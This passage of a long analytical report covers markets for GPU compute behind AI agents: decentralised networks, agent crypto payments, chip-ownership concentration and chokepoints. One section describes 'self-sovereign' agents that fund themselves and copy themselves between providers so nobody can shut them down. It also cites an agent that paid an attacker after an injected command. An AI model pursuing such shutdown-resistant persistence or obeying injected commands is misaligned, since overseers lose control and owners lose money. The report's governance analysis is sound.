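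Most of the measured slowdown comes from loading the model. On H100-generation chips, data enters the GPU at only about 4 gigabytes a second, so loading 70 gigabytes, half of the 70-billion-parameter model, takes about 18 seconds. The link between two such GPUs is also unencrypted, which is a problem for this model because it needs two H100s. The newer Blackwell chips remove the loading bottleneck.

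Physical access is a more serious weakness. Flashbots, a blockchain infrastructure developer, warns that someone with access to the server can break a TEE, for example with a device that intercepts traffic to the memory. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated such an attack, TEE.fail, with equipment costing less than $1,000, and extracted keys that let them forge attestations. A hyperscaler's customer can rely on the company to guard its buildings and, as Flashbots notes in another article, has legal recourse if something goes wrong. On a decentralised network, the person with physical access is the host, a stranger whom the customer wants to keep out.

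Cryptographic proofs let a customer check a result without trusting the host or the chip maker. The host expresses the calculation as a set of equations and produces a short proof that this model produced this output from this input. Checking the proof is far faster than repeating the work, but producing it is slow. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, which a data-centre GPU can complete in about a second. Faster designs exist in theory. The host still sees the customer's data, because it has to do the calculation. Because proofs are so slow to produce and TEEs are vulnerable to their owners, repeating a random sample of the work is probably the most practical check for an operator who buys answers from unknown hosts.

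### The size of the networks

Reliable figures are scarce. TokenPost gives Messari's quarterly averages for Akash, and *Akash Network AKT* (2026), from the investment blog indiebuidl, quotes a later count from the network's data feed. Livepeer's *Real-time AI Video Drives Q1 ATHs* (2026) gives Messari's figure for another GPU network that processes video. TXID News repeats a claim by io.net. For comparison, *What Does Quake AI Do?* (Sean, 2026) reports one neocloud's billings.

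| Provider | Period | GPUs | Revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash (TokenPost) | January–March 2026 | 334 available, 84 in use | $253,250 |
| Akash (indiebuidl) | 23 June 2026 | 249 in total, 119 in use | – |
| Livepeer (Livepeer) | January–March 2026 | – | $257,300 in fees |
| io.net (TXID News) | Early 2026 | Over 300,000 "verified", by its own claim | – |
| Quake AI (Sean) | July–September 2026 | – | $68.2 million |

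In the quarters compared here, Quake AI billed about 270 times as much as Akash's hosts earned. Quake AI is itself small next to a hyperscaler such as Amazon, whose cloud business had sales of $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025, though that figure covers much more than GPU time. The 20,000-chip training cluster described in the first section has 80 times as many GPUs as Akash had in June.

Most Akash rentals are small. An average of 583 leases were active at any time in the first quarter, and each brought in about $4.80 a day on average, enough to pay for little more than three hours on an H100 at $1.50 an hour. The number of new leases rose 27% from the previous quarter, but revenue fell 45%. Many leases probably use no GPU, since an agent's program can run without one if the model runs elsewhere.

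Advertised capacity can be far larger than what a customer can rent. In its review of 2025, Akash Network reported more than 1,000 GPUs deployed, but the June count was 249. Both may be accurate if the larger number includes machines that have since left the network. The io.net claim is harder to assess because it is unclear how much of the network's capacity is in use. TXID News also reports roughly 18,000 active leases on Akash, about 30 times Messari's average, so TXID's figures deserve little weight.

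Measured utilisation depends on which GPUs are counted. Messari's averages imply that customers were using 25% of Akash's GPUs in the first quarter, although TokenPost gives 33.7%. The June count implies 48%. Overclock Labs' *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) reports 59% in February and 72% in May, but only for data-centre GPUs that the network subsidises.

The subsidy comes from Akash's community pool, a shared fund of AKT. Overclock Labs' *PIP3.5* set out a budget of $1.67 million to rent 120 GPUs for a year, including 24 H100s at $1.50 an hour. The 120 GPUs equal almost half the number on the network in June. Customers pay to use the rented GPUs, and most of the revenue goes back to the pool.

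Daily revenue rose from $2,297 in February to $4,950 in May, or about $1.8 million a year. Overclock Labs proposed to keep 10% of revenue from the open market and 30% from reservations. Even if all the revenue came from the subsidised GPUs, that would leave the pool with between $1.26 million and $1.63 million, not quite enough to recover its costs. At the $7,500 a day the company projected for June, the pool would make a profit. So there are paying customers, but it was not yet clear in May that they would cover the full cost of the hardware. Some demand is also subsidised, since Akash Network offers new users a $100 free trial, according to its *Core Concepts*.

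Dependence on subsidies makes the supply unstable. Akash's GPU capacity fell by more than half in the first quarter, probably in part because earlier subsidised contracts were ending. Hosts who earn crypto-tokens also risk those tokens losing value. Daodu reports that Render's token has lost 89% of its value since the network moved to Solana, so a fixed token reward worth $1 an hour before the move would now be worth 11 cents. Hosts with other uses for their GPUs would have good reason to leave.

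### Jobs that suit scattered hosts

Allen and colleagues report that Theta, another decentralised network, advertises discounts of 50–70%, and that Akash claims average savings of 70–85% compared with Amazon's cloud. These are the sellers' own claims, and the size of the saving depends heavily on the price used for comparison. An H100 at $1.50 an hour is 88% cheaper than the highest hyperscaler price in the previous section, $12.29, but only 45% cheaper than the neocloud average of $2.74.

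Allen and colleagues also argue that the price of a GPU-hour can be misleading, and that buyers should compare how many text tokens they get per dollar. If interruptions or a slow connection halve the output of the $1.50 GPU, the work it would normally do in an hour costs $3.00, more than at the neocloud. They recommend that networks publish the bandwidth between their machines, and call for independent measurements of which jobs the networks suit.

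Decentralised networks are best suited to inference that can wait, such as summarising meetings or reviewing documents. Many agent tasks can also tolerate delay. Allen and colleagues cite a delay of about 73 milliseconds between Amazon's data centres in Virginia and northern California. If each round of a 50-round task incurs this delay once, the task takes less than four seconds longer. Customers may prefer a nearby host for a voice assistant that must answer immediately.

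The GPUs running one model should still be close together. If an operator splits a model between two distant hosts and each text token incurs the same 73-millisecond delay, a single agent can write at most 14 a second, compared with the 50 assumed earlier. Even DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, fits on 16 H100s, so one well-equipped host can run it. Training requires GPUs to exchange far more data, which is partly why Overclock Labs has been adding support for InfiniBand, a fast connection between servers.

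Home GPUs have less memory. Akash Network (2026) describes a trial programme, Homenode, that lets individuals rent out gaming GPUs such as the RTX 4090 (24 gigabytes) and 5090 (32 gigabytes) for inference. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 70 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so a single gaming card can only run an agent on a smaller model.

Unknown hosts are a poor fit for confidential work. An agent's record may contain passwords, private emails or customer files, and without a trusted execution environment (TEE) the host can copy them from memory without the operator noticing. For such work, an operator has good reason to pay more for a provider with secure buildings and a legally enforceable contract.

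## Letting an agent buy its own compute

On a marketplace such as Akash or io.net, a customer can rent a machine entirely through software, so the customer could be an agent. The agent would need a way to pay, an account, a spending limit and someone responsible for what it does with the machine. A person's card and account supply all of these, because the bank knows who the holder is, sets a limit and can reverse a payment, and the provider has a name to contact. An agent inherits these arrangements if it uses its operator's card or account, but may have none of them if it has its own money.

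An agent's money usually sits in a crypto wallet, which is a pair of cryptographic keys. No bank has to open it, and any program with the private key can spend from it. Most agents' wallets hold stablecoins, tokens whose issuer aims to keep each worth a fixed amount, usually a dollar. The most common is USDC, issued by the company Circle.

### A payment under x402

The x402 protocol, which the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, makes payment part of a web request. Cloudflare's *x402* describes the steps. Suppose an agent's program requests a $0.02 answer from a hosted model. The server replies with status code 402 ("Payment Required"), the price, the crypto-token and blockchain it accepts, and the seller's address. The program signs an authorisation for $0.02 and repeats the request with the signature attached. The seller checks the signature and records the payment on the blockchain,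 or has a company called a facilitator do both, and then sends the answer. The agent needs no account or password with the seller.

A fixed price suits inference badly because nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has written it. Coinbase's *How it works* describes an alternative in which the buyer authorises a maximum and pays only for what it uses. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that only 259 of about 25,000 listed services offered this option, and 185 of those belonged to one address that had never settled a payment.

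The usual argument for x402 is that card fees are too high for small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard US online card fee of 2.9% plus $0.30, so a thousand separate $0.02 answers would cost $20 and incur about $300 in fees. But an operator who buys $20 of credit in advance pays a single fee of $0.88. The saving therefore matters mainly to an agent that buys from many sellers, each too rarely to justify a prepaid balance. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* similarly says that the sellers it describes also accept cards, and that x402 lets a developer or agent try a tool once without subscribing. A GPU rental payment may be $36, and the $1.34 card fee on it is hardly an obstacle.

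| | Person's card | Prepaid account with an access key | Agent's wallet using x402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the seller can identify | The cardholder, through the bank | Whoever opened the account, if the seller checked | A wallet address |
| Who can block a payment | The bank, card network or seller | The seller | The seller, facilitator or stablecoin issuer |
| Remedy for a mistaken payment | The bank can often reverse it | The seller can refund it | The recipient has to send it back |
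| Limit on spending | The card's limit | The balance, unless it refills automatically | The balance, plus any limits in the wallet software |

Mistakes can be expensive. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent that meant to tip someone $100 but sent crypto tokens worth $450,000. Another sent $100,000 to an attacker who had slipped it a command. Wallet limits help only if they cap total spending. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026), the controls in Cloudflare's planned agent wallets apply to single payments, not to sequences of them. With a limit of $1 per payment, an agent stuck in a loop paying $0.10 every second would still spend $8,640 a day.

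### How much agents spend this way

Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. Over 87% were for less than ten cents. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports that model inference was the largest category of purchase in the same data.

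Most of these payments probably had no independent buyer. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group of wallets. Another 64% passed between linked wallets, such as those with the same funder. Some of those may be honest bookkeeping by a company that holds wallets for its customers, but they aren't evidence of separate buyers. Facilitators pay the blockchain's fees, so inflating the number of payments costs the payer almost nothing. Ling and colleagues could trace only $188,000 to services they could name, and estimated genuine demand at no more than $20.3 million.

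Genuine buyers need not be agents either, since an ordinary script leaves the same record. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, started with $52.7 million of payments on three blockchains and excluded those most likely to be non-commercial. Of the remaining $25.6 million, between 0.6% and 7.5% looked like spending by agents, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. Hodge puts the monthly volume in 2026 at $5,000–11,000. At $2.74 an hour, $11,000 would rent five or six H100s for a month. The test may miss agents that repeatedly buy one service at a fixed price, but the market would still be very small if the true figure were ten times higher. Nearly all agents still run on compute that a person or company has arranged to pay for.

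### Self-sovereign agents

Even an agent with its own wallet usually spends an allowance. Grigera Naón reports that about 90% of the active wallets Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, which suggests that developers keep topping them up. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider what would change if the agent earned the money. They define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

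- **Operational independence:** it carries out tasks without real-time human oversight.
- **Resource autonomy:** it acquires and spends enough to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between providers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

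An agent could have some of these properties without the others. Qu and colleagues describe a stage at which an agent pays its own way but depends on one host or account, and whoever controls that can stop it however much money it has. It reaches this stage when

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

At the $0.14 to $1.10 per agent-hour estimated earlier, inference alone would cost an agent that runs continuously about $100 to $800 a month. A lone agent has nobody to share GPUs with, so it would do better to use a hosted model, but the company hosting the model could then refuse to serve the agent.

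Qu and colleagues identify four barriers to agents funding themselves. There is little evidence that agents can earn a living from realistic work, few tests measure revenue and cost together, small errors accumulate over long tasks, and an agent that rewrites its own strategy may lose abilities it had. As evidence of the first barrier, they cite a 2025 benchmark in which the best agents completed 2.5% of freelance projects. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents could earn now. The lack of profit figures is a more serious problem. One agent they mention made about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, but that is revenue before costs. Qu and colleagues also argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, so failure at most jobs would not rule out self-funding.

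Researchers also study whether agents could spread to other machines without permission, although Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* notes that the rogue agents in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face did not try to obtain replacement compute.

### Early cases

The Conway automaton, released in February 2026, is an open-source agent built to pay for itself. Its creator, Sigil Wen, says it needs no human operator. Christopher (2026) explains in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that the agent wakes at set intervals, checks its tasks and wallet, cuts back when money is short and stops when the balance reaches zero. It buys servers and inference from Conway Cloud, which takes stablecoins and asks for no account or proof of identity. Christopher adds that nobody had verified whether the service worked at any meaningful scale.

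People still have to install the program and put the first money in its wallet, and Wen bought the physical servers behind Conway Cloud. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, reports that thousands of agents were running and that $1,000 server credits disappeared within minutes. Wen was vague about what the agents earned.

According to figures a user posted on the project's public issue tracker, their automaton completed 276 goals in 14 days, spent $39.26 on inference and earned nothing. The agent was cheap to run, at about 12 cents an hour, but it had no customers. Many of its goals were to write proposals, and it had set those goals itself. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post published under an agent's name, Fortune Cat describes more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud with $7.61 of credit left, but the balance doesn't show where the money came from.

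A more striking story has the same problem. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that a Japanese team gave six agents $600 each and no instructions. Five ran out of money, and one was still running five months later after seeking paid software work and selling books. Enterprise DNA is a secondary source and warns that the sample is tiny. Even if the account is accurate, $600 over five months is 16 cents an hour, more than the Conway user's agent cost to run, so the survivor could have lasted that long without earning anything.

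Marino and Juels report that a chatbot called Truth Terminal received a wallet containing a crypto-token and promoted the token until the holding was worth over $1 million. This was a speculative gain on a gift, not payment for work. No financial accounts show that an agent in any of these cases covered its compute costs by selling something to outsiders.

An agent that rents GPUs from io.net relies on an account with the company. io.net's documentation, *Agent Cloud*, tells the user to copy an access key from the company's dashboard and give it to the agent, and io.net can presumably cancel that key. Other descriptions of the service suggest more independence. The company's announcement, carried in The Green Sheet's *News From the Wire*, says that an agent can find, rent and manage a GPU independently. BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026) goes further and describes a service without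 identity forms or a login.

The agent can then choose a GPU, get a price and request the machine itself. If the account is short of credit, io.net returns an x402 bill, which the agent can pay in USDC before trying again. The smallest top-up is $1. The agent can also pay to extend a rental that is about to expire, so it can keep going after its prepaid credit runs out, as long as its wallet has funds.

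### For and against open access

*The Agent Economy* (2026) makes an ambitious case for letting software buy freely. Its agents have identities independent of any human operator, hold their own wallets and build reputations from verifiable records of past work. A seller could then judge an agent by its record and prepayment, without asking who owns it. Wen also argues that it is safer to develop autonomous agents openly than behind closed doors. io.net's chief executive argues that, without automated purchasing, small developers pay hyperscaler prices or lose weeks to procurement. That is a good reason to automate purchases but not to make them anonymous, since io.net automates them for customers who have accounts.

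Marino and Juels argue that crypto creates new ways to cause harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Banks can halt or reverse a payment and freeze an account, but generally nobody can do this on a blockchain. An agent that is faulty, misaligned or under a criminal's control could therefore keep trading and spend the proceeds on compute. Investigators may be unable to connect its wallet to a person, or even tell that an agent controls it. Automaticity comes from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that release money when a condition is met. Because payment is guaranteed, strangers have less reason to care whom they supply, and a compute seller may not know that the buyer is an agent.

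They acknowledge weak points in this case: exchanges that convert crypto into ordinary money often identify their customers, the ledger is public, and some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. The ability to freeze funds matters a great deal here, because Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 payments by value were in USDC, whose issuer, Circle, can block addresses. A compute provider can also stop service even if the payment is irreversible. The autonomy argument is therefore weaker for compute than for, say, a fraudulent smart contract that nobody can delete. Anonymity is the more serious problem, because Circle or a provider can act only after someone has worked out which wallet or account to block.

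Christopher reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, opposes agents that lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. An agent designed to survive on its own income lengthens that loop even if its owner is known and every payment is legal.

### What a provider can require

A compute provider could refuse agents altogether. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, reports that Amazon and JPMorgan block them. A compute provider would find this harder than a shop or a bank would, because its ordinary customers also use software to rent machines, and an agent with a person's access key looks much like any other script. The provider can more easily refuse customers who won't name a responsible person.

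Under a sponsor rule, a person or firm opens the account, passes any required identity checks and accepts responsibility for the agent. The agent gets its own key, which the provider can cancel without closing the sponsor's other work. The key should expire unless the sponsor renews it, because a sponsor may lose interest while the agent keeps paying. Public registries of agents are no substitute for a sponsor. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities under one standard, ERC-8004, which links an agent's wallet to records of its abilities and reputation. Nearly 62% were on a single blockchain, which had only about one feedback record for every 20 agents. Hodge points out that naming an owner is voluntary and nobody verifies it.

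Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal status, so that courts could fine them or require insurance, but warn that owners might use that status to avoid liability. They prefer to make the agent's funds available for claims and also keep the people who deploy it or profit from it liable. A provider could apply the same idea by holding a deposit from the sponsor.

Spending caps work with or without a sponsor. They should cover the total over a day or month, including automatic top-ups, and the provider should enforce them itself. Jin and colleagues found that missing security controls were the most common type of problem among 377 reported in software for such agents. Marino and Juels suggest wallets that need both a human's and the agent's signature, but worry that people will approve requests without thinking. Nobody can review thousands of two-cent payments, so human approval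 is better kept for renting another machine or raising the cap.

Allowing anonymous prepaid purchases up to a monthly limit would preserve some privacy and convenience. With a $50 limit, one wallet could rent an H100 for about 18 hours a month. But wallets cost almost nothing to create, and someone with 1,000 of them could keep 25 H100s running all month. A provider could group wallets by funder, as Ling and colleagues did when looking for linked payments, and apply one limit to each group. However, if a company funds all its users' wallets from one account, those unrelated customers would have to share a limit. It would be safer to allow anonymous purchases only for hosted models, where the provider can refuse individual requests, and to require a sponsor for renting whole GPUs.

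## Measuring who controls GPU capacity and who can run agents

A provider that requires a named sponsor keeps an operator out only if no other seller will serve that operator without one. Counting the sellers is hard because the company that owns a GPU often has no control over whose agents run on it.

Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is one example. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, lists SpaceX's AI division as the owner and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as the user. SpaceX collects the rent, but Anthropic decides which customers its models serve. Different measures of control therefore point to different gatekeepers:

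| Measure | What it counts | Gatekeeper it identifies | At Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ownership | Chips a company has bought | Whoever can decline to rent them out | SpaceX |
| Data-centre operation | Sites a company runs, often by electrical power | Whoever can disconnect the machines | SpaceX |
| Rental revenue | What customers pay for GPU time | The sellers a new customer would approach | SpaceX |
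| Contractual right to use | Capacity a customer has reserved | Whoever chooses the workloads | Anthropic |

The chain can be longer elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft rents GPUs from neoclouds and re-rents them to its own customers. The neocloud may also lease its building. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that a single hyperscaler leases about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, so a ranking of Chinese data-centre landlords would omit the most important tenant.

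Rental revenue would be the most useful measure for someone looking for a GPU, but companies rarely report GPU rents separately from the rest of their cloud sales. The best public data are on chip ownership.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owned the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, based on peak 8-bit arithmetic speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

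To reach these figures, Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer sold, mainly from its revenue, and then divides the chips among buyers. For Nvidia, it starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It splits that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each buyer's capital spending. It then runs a simulation that varies the uncertain inputs many times to produce a 90% range. For Google's TPUs, the range is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

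Other sources of error fall outside that range. The Chinese total excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024, which would add roughly half a percentage point to China's share. Epoch's newsletter also gives the five companies' share as about two-thirds, slightly below the 71% it reports elsewhere. The choice of which chips to count matters more. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts only Nvidia GPUs in its ranking of owners and operators, and such a count leaves out nearly 80% of Google's capacity.

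Shares of use look quite different. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for advertising, search and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
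| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold 20 million by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of the running capacity.

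### A concentration index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which the first section used for the chip supply chain, adds up the squares of the owners' shares. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are 25% of the 20 million sold, and Meta's 2.3 million are 11.5%. That leaves 34.5% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The table divides this remainder in proportion to their estimated shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 (21%, 9% and about 7.5%). This rough split probably understates Amazon's share because Amazon also designs its own chips.

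| Owner | Share of chips sold | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 19.3% | 373 |
| Meta | 11.5% | 132 |
| Amazon | 8.3% | 69 |
| Oracle | 6.9% | 48 |
| Chinese companies, combined | 5% | 0–25 |
| Everyone else, combined | 24% | 0–116 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **about 1,250–1,390** |

The last two groups contribute almost nothing if they consist of many small owners. The upper figures assume that one company owns all the Chinese chips and that no owner in the last group has more than 5% of the world total. The rough split makes only a moderate difference, because the index stays between about 1,150 and 1,610 as long as none of the three companies is larger than Google. Uncertainty about TPUs alone could move Google's contribution from 625 to anywhere between about 460 and 720.

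Even the highest of these totals is below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market, and far below the 8,100 for advanced chip packaging. But all five hyperscalers are American, and if the US government could direct them together, it would control 71% of the chips. That share alone contributes 5,041 points. GPU ownership is therefore moderately concentrated for a customer whom one company might refuse, but highly concentrated for one whom the US government wants to exclude.

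The index also counts chips that outsiders cannot rent. Meta has no cloud business, and Google says that only about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud. Meta's chips and the rest of Google's total about 4.8 million H100-equivalents, not counting GPUs that others have reserved.

### China's share and the Horinger site

Cottier and Bye (2026), writing for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, show how outsiders can estimate the capacity of a single site. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on each roof. From the units' type and size, they estimated how much heat each building could shed, and so how much power its computers could draw. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing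 equipment. Signs such as moving fans and a plume of vapour indicated that three of them were running.

The images don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier, which gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. They convert these to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger therefore has roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, or about an eighth at the top of the range. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

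According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), the AI company DeepSeek plans a larger site, a data centre of its own with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips. If each chip were twice as fast as a 910C, the site would have about 243,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a fifth of Colossus 2's present size.

China seems to have enough buildings and electricity to run more AI chips than it has. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there, compared with 56 in the United States, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, and 2 in Latin America. China has about 22% of the capacity they track but only 5% of the AI chips. The comparison is loose because the power figures cover every kind of data centre, and published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. Memory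 is a clearer constraint. Epoch AI puts the ratio of Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory to Huawei's at 73 to 1 in 2026.

The gap matters less for running agents than for training the largest models. If each pair of H100-equivalents serves between five agents on long tasks and 40 on short ones, as in the earlier cost example, Horinger could run between 200,000 and 1.6 million agents at once. H100-equivalents may also understate how well Chinese chips run agents, because that often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. Nvidia's B200 has about 3.3 times the arithmetic speed of the Ascend 910C, but Epoch AI puts its memory bandwidth at less than double the 910C's.

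### How concentration reaches an operator

When GPUs are scarce, sellers can choose their customers by more than price. Stevens quotes Khanna, the commitment insurer, as saying that some customers must sign for a year just to start research on certain hardware. Khanna also described two-year B300 contracts with 25–30% due upfront. At an illustrative $5 per GPU-hour, a server with eight of these GPUs would cost about $700,000 over two years, with $175,000 to $210,000 due at the start. A small company might be able to afford the monthly rent but not the deposit.

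An operator who uses a hosted model avoids the deposit, but model companies commonly cap how many text tokens an account can process each minute, and raise the cap for customers who spend more. The 50-round task from the first section reads 2.55 million text tokens. If it takes half an hour, the agent reads 85,000 tokens a minute, and an account with an illustrative limit of 2 million a minute could run only 23 such agents at once. Some companies don't count stored text towards the limit, which would allow considerably more agents.

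Large customers can reserve capacity before it reaches the open market. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, so the chips remain in its fleet for years. Epoch's May newsletter, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, considers what happens if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

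Even so, smaller customers would not necessarily get less compute than they have now. If total compute triples every year, as it did in 2025, the amount left for them would still grow almost twelvefold in the first two and a half years. Whether that is enough depends on demand, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for text tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of inference.

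Even the largest AI developers depend on compute rented from their rivals. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, although SpaceX develops the competing Grok models. Google, the largest owner of AI chips, also rents from SpaceX, and Meta rents from Google. These deals are evidence that rivalry alone doesn't stop a company from selling compute. The seller also gains some power over its competitor, because it could decline to renew the deal.

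The Information reports that some AI startups are renting out surplus servers through brokers, and this gives smaller customers another source of supply. A startup that resells 500 GPUs decides who uses them, but it doesn't appear in any table of chip owners. An operator that a hyperscaler has turned away might find a less demanding seller among these startups.

Fewer companies sell access to the strongest hosted models. SemiAnalysis reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have a large advantage over other clouds because they can sell leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and that such models earn the vast majority of revenue from hosted AI. Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud partners. Customers can therefore get Claude from several sellers, but every seller needs Anthropic's permission to offer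 it.

Providers can also refuse accounts because of where customers are based, what they plan to do or how they pay. They rarely publish how many applicants they refuse, so outsiders can't tell how common this is. Location matters more for legal and commercial reasons than for technical ones. An operator in Latin America can use a GPU in Virginia with a short delay if the seller accepts customers from the operator's country and export rules allow the sale. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, for example, so an operator there has to use Chinese models or find an intermediary.

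### Testing the chokepoint claim

A company is a chokepoint for an agent only if the operator cannot find another way to run it in time. The operator of a single agent on a modest model almost always can. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that one RTX 5090, a gaming GPU that then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December, and the best model in July scored 87%. The true lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

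Older cards also work. Bartlett measured a coding model writing 190 tokens a second on an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU from 2020, in *Qwen's coding model came last. Then I read its answers* (2026). That is nearly four times the speed assumed earlier for one agent. The model came last in Bartlett's first quality test and tied for first in a retest, so its quality score is less reliable than its measured speed.

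The lag between the best models and those that run on a single GPU may have grown since 2025. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, will fit on one RTX 5090 gaming GPU in roughly 18 months. If so, models that run on a gaming GPU trail the best open-weight models by at least a year and a half, and the best closed models by closer to two years.

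Operators with more hardware can stay much nearer the frontier. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. On its combined index of tests, the gap is about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a similar 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. At the rate closed models were improving, that lead meant they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as Anthropic's models.

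It is unclear whether the gap is closing. In Mozilla's data, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, the gap would soon disappear. But Epoch's estimate of the lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it has an interest in showing that open models are catching up, though its estimate of the lag, 4.4 months, is slightly longer than Epoch's.

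A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, but Epoch also found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Denying an operator access to the best closed models would not have prevented this.

The best open-weight models need far more than a gaming GPU. The 16 H100s that can hold DeepSeek-R1 cost about $44 an hour to rent at the neocloud average of $2.74 per GPU-hour. An operator with one agent would do better to buy text tokens from a company that hosts an open-weight model. Several companies can host the same model because none of them controls the parameters, so one company's refusal does little to stop the operator from using it.

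Running 10,000 agents would take between 500 and 4,000 H100s, assuming five to 40 agents per pair. Renting them would cost about $1 million to $8 million a month. Even 500 GPUs is twice the size of Akash's whole network in June 2026, though 4,000 is only 0.025% of the 16 million GPUs in operation worldwide. The operator would have to rent from one or more of the larger neoclouds or hyperscalers. There are few enough of these providers for a government to instruct, but enough that a refusal by one would mostly cause delay, which could last months in a sold-out market.

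| What the operator wants to run | Hardware | Who would have to refuse | Is there a chokepoint? |
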